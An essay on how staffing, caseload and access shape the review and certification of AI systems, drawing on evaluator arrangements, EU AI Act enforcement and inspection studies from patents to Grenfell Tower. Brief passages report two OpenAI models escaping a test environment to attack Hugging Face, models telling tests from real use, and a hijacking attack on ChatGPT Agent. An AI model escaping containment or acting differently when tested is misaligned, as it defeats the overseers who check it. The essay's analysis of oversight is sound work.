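# Staffing and Incentives in the Teams That Review and Certify AI Systems

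## Who reviews and certifies AI systems

Several kinds of organisation check AI systems. A company's own safety teams test a model before its release. Outside evaluators may test it too, usually under a contract with the company. Some products that the law treats as risky, such as AI software inside a medical device, need a certification body's approval before they go on sale, and public regulators can investigate them afterwards. These groups have access to different information, and their powers to act on a problem differ even more.

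The vocabulary of review and certification comes from older industries, and an electric kettle can illustrate it. A review is any examination of a system, or of evidence about it, that informs a decision to approve, release or keep using it. For example, before a new kettle goes on sale, one of the manufacturer's engineers reads the test results and advises whether the design is fit to sell. An audit is more structured. An auditor visits the factory, compares the production line point by point with a written standard, and records the finding in writing. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the kettle meets the standard. Shoppers can't tell whether the certification body is competent, so a higher body examines it and formally states that it is competent to certify kettles. This is called accreditation, and the people who do it may never examine a kettle themselves.

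Reviews of AI systems are routine, but auditing and certification are patchy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of "frontier" developers, meaning companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. According to the paper, the best current practice reaches only the lowest of four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper also recommends a scheme to accredit auditors, which does not exist yet.

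### A new model, from the developer to the regulator

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared in June 2026, is a convenient example because one of its outside evaluators listed what OpenAI had provided.

The first people to review an AI model work for its developer. They have the widest access because their employer owns the model, its training data and the monitoring records. Some follow a published policy on how the company will manage risks as its models grow more capable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Internal testing can change what a company releases. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But management decides whether to release a model,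 and can overrule the safety team.

Developers publish the outcome in a system card, the safety report released with a model. A safety case, which is more ambitious, is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. System cards vary a good deal between companies. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi found that Sol's card lacked a lot of what Anthropic, a rival developer, includes in its own.

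In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to run technical controls on its models, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, and engage an external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method.

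Third-party evaluators, the organisations outside a developer that test its models or safety measures, were also involved in Sol's case. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and the risks that follow. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a technical set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post, and had no vote on the release.

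An evaluator can influence what the developer tells the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), when METR examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, it saw five passages cut from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to amend the public report in line with the updated review.

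Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators, and both widened evaluators' access in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, except to customer data and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems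 and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), depending on the task.

Government institutes also test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. An agency without such an agreement may have to wait for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model and still had no access, while the UK institute had already tested it.

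The last reviewer to get involved is a regulator with legal powers, the European Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026, it began enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which, like Sol, can perform many different tasks. Providers must document certain information for the authorities, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains. The Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before launching a model.

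So far the office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early December the Greek outlet Newsit reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within weeks (*Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

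### A hiring tool and a medical device

The AI Act treats a tool for ranking job applicants quite differently. Employment is one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, along with education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, creates designation codes for outside assessors, but among the Annex III uses it does so only for biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. The company that makes a hiring tool will therefore do its own assessment of the tool.

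In practice, the company's own staff will check the tool against the Act's requirements, using documentation that they or their colleagues wrote. If they are satisfied, the company signs a declaration that the tool conforms and starts selling it. A national authority can later demand the documents and order the company to correct or withdraw the tool. Makers of some other tools in the listed areas can decide that their tool poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. They must write down their reasoning before the sale, and the authorities may ask to see it. A tool that ranks applicants cannot be exempted this way because it profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

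Manufacturers of many medical devices with AI software that reads scans must get a certificate from a notified body, a certification body that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law. The notified body receives the technical documentation, examines the manufacturer's quality management system, and grants or refuses the certificate. The manufacturer cannot sell the device without it. The national authority that designated the notified body oversees it and can restrict or withdraw the designation.

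The amended Act adds the AI requirements to this existing procedure, so one assessment covers both. Notified bodies that already work under EU product law may also assess the AI if an authority has checked them against some of the Act's requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some manufacturers will still avoid an outside assessor. Where product law lets a company assess itself because it has followed official technical standards, it may still do so if it also follows such standards, or equivalent EU specifications, for all the AI requirements.

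### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. For uses such as hiring, the EU moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, the two main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late too. This meant that much of the reviewing staff was not in place.

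The delay also means that more systems may go unassessed for years. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model with no assessment under the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. That gives providers a reason to launch early. However, providers and users of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

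Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's S.B. 53 the first US law regulating frontier developers. As enacted, it requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model, but not to hire an outside auditor.

| Layer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developer's internal review and public report | Partly law: EU duties for general-purpose models, and S.B. 53 in California. The White House accord is voluntary. |
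| Third-party evaluation | Voluntary, by contract with the developer |
| Testing by government institutes | Voluntary, by agreement |
| AI Office supervision of general-purpose models | Law, with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. |
| Self-assessment of a hiring tool | Law from 2 December 2027 |
| Notified body's assessment of a medical device containing AI | Device rules apply now; the AI requirements join them on 2 August 2028 |

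### Three ways a check can fail

A check can fail because nobody does it, because reviewers do not do it thoroughly enough, or because they do it well but examine the wrong thing. Adding reviewers can fix the first problem and often the second, but it will not help if they all examine the wrong thing.

Missing checks lower coverage, the share of items due for review that received any review. They are the easiest failure to spot because an outsider can count them. Mondaq reports that some of the AI Office's August requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, so there were no summaries to examine.

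A thin check is harder to detect from outside because it ends in a report like any other. It lacks depth, the effort that goes into each item, which people usually measure in hours or tests. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how much depth can affect the findings. Its team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

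Critics fear this kind of failure in OpenAI's new assessor programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It is too early to know whether the limits will hide anything important, but they do restrict the informal conversations in which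 outsiders learn where to look.

Evaluating the wrong thing is the most awkward failure, because the evaluation itself may be excellent. In one version, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, an evaluator tests a single component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole system or company. A sound conclusion may also mislead within weeks because developers keep adjusting their systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a careful test may measure only how a model behaves in tests.

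In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the two was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so a review timed to a public launch would have come too late for it. Some reviewers had already begun to look at AI systems before public launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. By contrast, a European Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the AI Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

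## How caseload affects what a reviewer finds

A reviewer's caseload is the number of reviews they are responsible for in a given period. If it grows but their working hours do not, they must leave some items out or spend less time on each, which can cause them to miss problems.

### Hours per item and the chance of finding a defect

Suppose that c reviewers each spend h hours a month on reviews, and that n items arrive in the month. If the reviewers divide their time equally, the number of hours per item is

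t = c × h / n

Here h is less than a full working month, because reviewers also attend meetings, answer questions and train new colleagues. If the number of items doubles, t halves, just as it would if half the team left.

The next step is to work out how t affects the chance of finding a defect. A simple search model assumes that the item contains one serious defect and that, for as long as it stays hidden, the reviewer is equally likely to come across it in any hour of looking. The chance of having missed it then shrinks by the same proportion every hour. After t hours, the chance that the reviewer has found it is

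1 − exp(−t/τ)

where exp is the exponential function and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of hours a reviewer would need, on average, to find the defect. A missing warning label on a kettle might have a τ of a few minutes. A fault that appears only under rare conditions might have a τ of hundreds of hours. A reviewer who searches for τ hours has a 63% chance of success. Doubling the time raises the chance to 86%, and tripling it to 95%.

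This example uses invented numbers. Four reviewers each have 120 hours a month for reviews, 480 in total. Every item contains one serious defect, and τ is 20 hours. In a quiet month, 12 items arrive and each gets 40 hours, so the team misses about 1.6 defects. In a busy month, 36 items arrive and each gets about 13 hours. The chance of finding any one defect drops from 86% to 49%, and the team misses about 18.5 defects. Coverage is 100% in both months, so a manager who counts only finished reviews will think the team has tripled its output.

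The team could instead have spent the busy month on 12 of the items and skipped the other 24.

| | Quiet month: 12 items, all reviewed | Busy month: 36 items, all reviewed | Busy month: 12 reviewed, 24 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per reviewed item | 40 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Defects found | 10.4 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Defects missed in reviewed items | 1.6 | 18.5 | 1.6 |
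| Defects in skipped items | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Whether skipping some items is better than hurrying the reviews of all of them depends on what happens to the skipped items. If no item may be released without a review, and developers fix whatever the reviewers find, skipping lets only 1.6 defective items through that month, while hurried reviews let through 18.5. If the skipped items go on sale anyway, hurried reviews are better, because they leave 18.5 defects unfound instead of 25.6. Reviewers in this model find defects fastest in their early hours on an item, so a team that cannot tell good items from bad ones finds the most defects by spreading its time evenly.

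Hurried reviews also make a clean report less informative. Suppose, more realistically, that only half of all items have a serious defect. If a 40-hour review finds nothing, there is still a 12% chance that the item has one, compared with 34% if the review took 13 hours.

Reviewers of complicated systems usually have to learn how the system works before they can search it for defects, which also weakens the case for spreading time thinly. If that learning takes ten hours per item, the team that reviews all 36 items has only about three hours left to search each one, and finds about 5.5 defects. The team that reviews only 12 has 30 hours to search each, and finds about 9.3. Later hours can also be more valuable than earlier ones when the danger lies in a combination of flaws, as in CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent.

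Hiring more reviewers reduces the number of missed defects, but each additional hire helps less. Eight reviewers could spend about 27 hours on each of the 36 items and would miss about 9.5 defects. Twelve could return to the full 40 hours per item and would still miss about five.

The weak point of this analysis is τ. A team can count its reviewers, hours and items, but it cannot directly measure how hard it is to find a defect that nobody has found. It can estimate τ by planting known defects and timing how long colleagues take to spot them, although planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer's evidence contains no trace of the defect, τ is effectively infinite and extra hours will not help.

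### Why full schedules create backlogs

The calculation so far treats a month's work as a pile that arrives on the first day and is gone by the last. In reality items arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. It assumes that items arrive at random and that the length of a review varies a lot (strictly, that it follows an exponential distribution). Then

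average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average length of a review

where ρ (rho) is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps each item waiting for the length of one review on average. At 80% busy, the average wait is four reviews, at 90% it is nine, and at 95% it is nineteen. If a review takes 40 hours and the reviewer has 120 hours a month, nineteen reviews take more than six months. At 100%, the queue keeps growing. The quiet month in the example above was already at 100%, since twelve 40-hour reviews used all 480 hours.

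Waits grow so fast because a reviewer with a full schedule has no spare time to catch up after a bad week. The average wait would be half as long if every review took the same time, and waits are shorter when a team shares one queue than when each reviewer has their own. But in both cases, waits still climb steeply as the schedule fills up.

A backlog in turn gives reviewers a strong reason to hurry. Suppose the reviewer who is busy 95% of the time cuts each review from 40 hours to 32. Items arrive as often as before, so ρ falls to 76%, and the average wait drops by 87%, from 760 working hours to about 100. In the search model, with τ still at 20 hours, the chance of missing a defect rises from 14% to 20%. Applicants and managers will notice the shorter queue within months, particularly if the reviewers have output targets, but it may take years for anyone to discover the additional missed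 defects, and nobody may ever trace them to the shorter reviews.

### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

Testing whether less time leads to fewer findings requires reviewers whose time per item changes while the items stay much the same. The US Patent Office comes close to this. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, largely by searching "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might already disclose the invention or make it obvious. The office allots examiners more hours per application in harder technical fields, but cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

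Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner with their own earlier record, so the results do not simply reflect who gets promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners are unlikely to get the easy ones.

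Grant rates rose with every promotion. Examiners granted 19 percentage points more of their applications at GS-14 than at GS-7, and the average grant rate was 68%. The increase was smaller in other versions of the analysis, down to about 9 points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

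The pattern of rejections fits a shortage of time. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. Obviousness rejections fell by about 4 percentage points as a share of all rejections between GS-7 and GS-14. Senior examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they searched less. The extra patents seem to have been less valuable. Owners were about 21 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner was at GS-14 when granting it.

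Besides changing the hours, promotion to the top grades lets examiners sign off on their own decisions. Two findings count against the idea that grant rates rose because examiners became careless once nobody was checking. First, the rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't bring that right. Second, the rate jumped after each promotion and eventually drifted down as the examiner spent more time in the new grade, while carelessness would be unlikely to appear overnight and then wear off. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than new arrivals at that grade.

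Learning is a better explanation for the drift. Between promotions, examiners get quicker at building a case for rejection, which lowers τ in the search model. The next promotion then cuts t again. Earlier research had found that examiners with more years in the job granted more patents, but according to Frakes and Wasserman, it lacked the data to separate the effect of experience from that of promotion. Some reduction in hours is reasonable because experienced examiners do work faster, but the office seems to take away more time than experience saves.

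Frakes and Wasserman concede that they cannot rule out from the patent data that supervisors informally relax their checks as examiners are promoted. They infer that many of the additional grants were mistakes by assuming that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly, but they did not establish that any particular patent was invalid. The study therefore supports the direction the search model predicts but cannot confirm the model's exact shape, because nobody knows how many applications deserved rejection.

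The errors tended towards approval because US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot give a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Time pressure could produce different errors under a different rule. If a safety team must show that an AI model is dangerous to stop its release, too little time will lead to more releases. If the developer must show that the model is safe, a rushed team is more likely to cause delays.

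### Late in the day and at the height of the season

Food-safety inspections suggest that some hours of review are less effective than others, although the search model treats them all as equal. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) examined whether an inspector's schedule affects what the inspector reports. Their data included 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second, according to a supplement to the later journal article.

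Food safety inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*. They cited 5.1% fewer when a visit might prolong their shift. These effects are modest compared with those in the patent study, but the 3.2% drop compounds, so the fifth restaurant of the day would get about 12% fewer citations than if it had been first. A manager could reduce the harm without hiring anyone, for example by sending inspectors to the riskiest kitchens in the morning.

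Inspectors' standards also shift with what they have just seen. In the journal article *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the same researchers found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. Two equally dirty kitchens could therefore get different reports because of where the inspector had been just before. Lighter caseloads would not necessarily prevent this, since it can happen to an inspector with only two visits in a day.

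Financial auditors in Korea have a predictable peak in workload. Over 90% of Korean companies end their financial year in December, so auditors must do most of their fieldwork (gathering evidence at the client after the year ends) in the same few weeks. Korean law requires audit firms to publish the dates of this fieldwork and the hours worked by staff of each rank. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021), in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, used these records to study 1,016 audits for the 2014 financial year. They defined an audit firm's busy season as the period in which it was doing fieldwork for more than a fifth of its clients at once. Around two thirds of the audits fell mainly within that period.

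Errors later came to light in 14.8% of the accounts from busy-season audits and 10.1% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the clients, the odds of an error were about 19% higher in the busy season. Fieldwork lasted an average of 7.1 days in the busy season and 8.3 days outside it, with about the same number of auditors on each job. The main shortage was of senior auditors, who gather much of the evidence. They spent about 305 hours per audit after the year's end in the busy season, compared with 329 outside it, and on one estimate they worked more than 12 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork.

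Partners and juniors worked a larger share of the hours in busy-season audits, but partners can do little if the evidence they review is incomplete. Quality suffered less when senior and junior auditors worked a larger share of the hours, and when the firm had done more of the work before the year's end. Starting earlier is an obvious remedy because the rush comes every January, but Heo and colleagues found no sign that firms moved more work earlier for their busy-season clients.

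When Heo and colleagues counted only material errors, those big enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, they no longer found an effect. The sample may have been too small, because only 91 of the audits involved a material error, compared with 134 that involved an error of any size. Managers also have an incentive to classify material errors as minor. But auditors who are short of time may let small errors go and focus on catching the important ones.

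Research on audit partners, summarised by the European Accounting Association, somewhat supports this last explanation. Partners with compressed workloads did slightly worse on accruals, which are a company's estimates of income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, but they were no more likely to be sanctioned. The researchers suggest that auditors probably give more attention to high-risk areas, so a heavy workload need not lead to disasters such as fraud.

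### Why more inspections may change little

Reviewers who know which items are likely to be bad can find more defects by spending more of their time on those items. In a variation on the invented busy month, with the same 36 items and 480 hours, 12 items each have a 90% chance of containing a serious defect and the other 24 each have a 10% chance. On average there are 13.2 defects to find. A team that gives every item the same time finds about 6.4 of them. A team that spends all its hours on the 12 high-risk items finds about 9.3, even though it reviews only a third of the items. But if the 12 items it picks are no worse than the rest, it finds only 3.8.

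An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested how much the choice of target matters. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an understaffed environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Even the doubled rate only brought inspections closer to what the law required. The researchers also assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where to go. The plants improved their compliance only slightly, which suggests that a shortage of inspections was not the main cause of the pollution.

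Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that most of the plants had installed the equipment the regulator required, and that it cut pollution sharply when they used it. The regulator could punish plants and sometimes shut them down, but it reserved such penalties for those far over the legal limit, many of which it already visited often. When officials chose for themselves which plants to inspect, they went to half of them less than once a year and to the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times.

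The extra inspections found many more plants with readings above the limit or above twice the limit. However, the number with readings over five or ten times the limit, the plants that the regulator might punish, was the same as in the control group. The owner of an average plant could have been inspected every day without facing a penalty, and so had little reason to pay to run the equipment. The main response came from plants that would have been just over the limit, which moved to just under it.

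This is why the Gujarat result does not contradict the patent study. A patent examiner who finds the right document can reject the application, so an extra hour of searching directly affects the decision. In Gujarat, a finding of moderate pollution usually led to nothing. Outside evaluators of AI models could face the same problem. METR had no vote on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, so more hours of testing could have affected that decision only if OpenAI chose to act on the results or feared the public's reaction to them.

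The experiment also supports letting inspectors use their judgement about where to look. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's decisions to the experimental data, and they estimate that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Random inspections are still useful because they can reveal bad plants that officials do not suspect. Here they suggested that the regulator was overlooking few of the extreme polluters.

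Even so, the regulator knew little about how much most plants polluted. Inspectors judged a plant's emissions for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each, or roughly one hour out of 8,760. A plant that was clean during the checks could easily be filthy for the rest of the year, and more visits of the same kind would help little. The researchers suggest sensors that send readings to the regulator continuously, or stronger audits, which they tested in a separate experiment in Gujarat that changed how auditors were paid. They also suggest milder, more certain penalties, so that owners would face a penalty even for moderate violations.

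## What accident inquiries found about understaffed inspectors

The patent and audit studies show that hurried reviewers miss more on average. Accident investigators start with one defect that killed people and work out why nobody stopped it. They can question witnesses and read an inspector's notes, so they often learn exactly what the inspector skipped and why. But they already know the outcome, which can make any missed visit look decisive. They also don't investigate overstretched inspectors whose buildings never caught fire. Inquiry reports are therefore good evidence of how a staff shortage can let a defect through, but not of how often it does.

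### The surveyor at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. These panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. The local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, was responsible for checking the refurbishment against the Building Regulations. It gave the job to John Hoban, a senior surveyor who had worked in its building control department for more than 25 years.

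Hoban told the public inquiry that a restructuring in September 2013 cut the department from 12 people to four or five, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects’*. By 2016 he was covering work that three colleagues used to do and had an average of 130 projects open at once. The council had also disbanded a special projects team that used to handle complicated jobs like Grenfell. Hoban got the tower because it was in his area, although he had never reviewed the recladding of a high-rise. He testified that he chose which sites to visit partly by whether he had worked with the people there before, according to Construction Management's *Grenfell was building control officer’s first high-rise recladding*.

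In 2014 the Grenfell building control inspector approved plans that lacked basic information about the cladding. He attached conditions to the approval, but nobody has found them in writing. He also accepted, without checking, a claim that the insulation was suitable for tall buildings. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’* explains that the insulation had passed the relevant fire test only as part of a wall with non-combustible cement panels. The builders had not fitted cavity barriers around the windows to stop fire spreading through the gap behind the cladding, and he did not check for them.

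Hoban testified that he had looked up the certificate for the panels but had perhaps read only the first page, which gave them a rating called Class 0. Later pages mentioned that the panels also came with a fire-rated core. He may not have read the certificate at all. In its *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the Grenfell Tower Inquiry treated his recollection as unreliable because he had not mentioned the certificate in any of his written statements. The certificates also had problems, which a surveyor would not find by reading one page at most.

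John Allen, who managed the department, disputed that Hoban had too much work. Allen accepted that Hoban might have had up to 130 projects at one point, but said the total was misleading because some had not started and others had gone 90 days without an inspection. FPA's *RBKC and building control give evidence at inquiry* reports that the highest number Allen had seen was 121, of which only around 30 were current. He also said that competition from private firms had reduced the department's work, that Hoban's count was not the highest in the team, and that Hoban had never specifically asked for more time on Grenfell.

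The two figures imply very different workloads. Hoban said he tried to visit Grenfell once a month. A month has about 21 working days, so a surveyor visiting 30 sites monthly would make about three visits every two days, which sounds manageable. A surveyor with 130 sites would make about six visits a day, on top of checking plans and answering emails. Both men could have been right about the numbers, since an open project may need no attention for months.

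However, if Allen left out projects that had gone 90 days without an inspection, an overworked surveyor who stopped visiting a site would appear to have less work. Grenfell could have dropped off such a list, because Hoban did not go there for 94 days between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while contractors were installing the cladding.

That gap is the clearest link between workload and a missed check. Hoban had taken on an extra area that spring, with about 55 jobs by his estimate, and felt he should visit those first. He said he had asked for help in April 2015 and that managers adopted none of his suggestions. After giving evidence, Allen handed over notes of their meetings, which showed that Allen had known Hoban was struggling to carry out site visits between May 2014 and October 2015.

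The inquiry concluded that Hoban was clearly overstretched and that the quality of his work suffered. It still held him primarily responsible for the department's failure, but said that an excessive workload and poor management had hampered him and made the failure more likely. It said the management failings played a significant part.

Hoban might have approved the tower even with more time, because his errors arose partly from lacking the knowledge the job required. A second surveyor with the same gaps could have approved it too. In the inquiry's view, Hoban's two worst errors were failing to recognise that the panels and the insulation were highly combustible, though he had seen both on site. He had not read the main guidance on the fire performance of cladding, did not think himself qualified to interpret fire tests, and told the inquiry he had not known what polyethylene was. He also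 missed badly installed cavity barriers on the visits he did make.

He also trusted the architects and other professionals on the project to make sure the work complied, while several of them said they were relying on building control to do that.

Staff numbers and expertise are hard to separate here. A team of 12 can keep a few people who specialise in difficult buildings, but a team of five that divides the borough by geography will eventually send a generalist to one. Allen did not know that Grenfell was Hoban's first project of this type, and the department had no quality management system that might have exposed the weaknesses in Hoban's work.

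The council has since changed its review procedures as well as its headcount. In *The Council's response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* (2024), Kensington and Chelsea Council accepted the findings and said it had quadrupled building control's funding since 2017. Two qualified professionals must now review every decision, and a technical manager must go through the whole case file before signing a completion certificate. Surveyors need outside assessments of their competence, which determine the types of building they can work on alone.

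### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental ran in the North Sea, exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the explosion to a pump that was out of service for maintenance. The day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework and fitted a metal plate over the opening. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and flammable liquid escaped past the plate. Occidental's written permit system should have prevented such a mistake, but staff habitually ignored parts of it.

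An inspector from the UK's Department of Energy had visited Piper Alpha in June, only weeks before the disaster, partly to follow up an earlier death on the platform. The permit system and a poor handover between shifts had also contributed to that death. The inspector came away satisfied. In *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), Cullen judged the department's inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety, and found that they had missed obvious deficiencies.

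Cullen accepted that the inspectorate had long been short of staff and that inspectors had too little guidance, but he objected more fundamentally to the type of inspection. He doubted that brief visits to sample the state of a platform could ever reveal how well a company managed safety. Filling the vacancies would have produced more of these visits. To discover that the permit system was largely not followed in practice, an inspector would have had to compare the permits with the work under way or sit through a few shift changes.

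He therefore recommended that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation, and that the regulator examine how they managed safety as well as the condition of their equipment. He also wanted a different regulator, and in 1991 the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety.

The number of US offshore inspectors became an issue after a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was the regulator. A departmental board that examined MMS later that year counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities, or fewer than five each.

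The comparison suggests that the Gulf was badly short of inspectors, but it is crude because it counts a small unmanned platform the same as a large one with a crew. It also has little bearing on the Deepwater Horizon, which inspectors had visited on 1 April, less than three weeks before the blowout, without citing any violations.

The presidential commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that MMS's resources had not kept up with the industry. The agency's budget was lowest in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deep water. But the commission was at least as worried about what the staff knew and what the rules covered. MMS employees often lacked the training and engineering experience to judge whether a company was drilling safely.

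One critical mistake on the rig was misreading a negative-pressure test, in which the crew reduces the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The results indicated that the cement had not sealed the well, but the crew and BP's representatives on board convinced themselves that the test had succeeded. MMS regulations did not require this test or explain how to interpret it. An inspector present during the test might have spotted the problem, but one who was checking the rig against the regulations would have had no violation to cite in how the crew handled the test.

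The commission also found that MMS had a conflict of interest because it collected billions of dollars in revenue from the drilling it was supposed to regulate. The commission attributed the agency's weakness partly to political and industry resistance to tougher regulation. More inspectors would have helped with routine work, but they would still have enforced incomplete rules for an agency with that conflict. The Interior Department later split up MMS, separating safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection.

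### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with its crew of seven. Both investigations found that the agency had weakened its safety staff. Like safety teams at AI developers, these staff worked inside the organisation they were checking.

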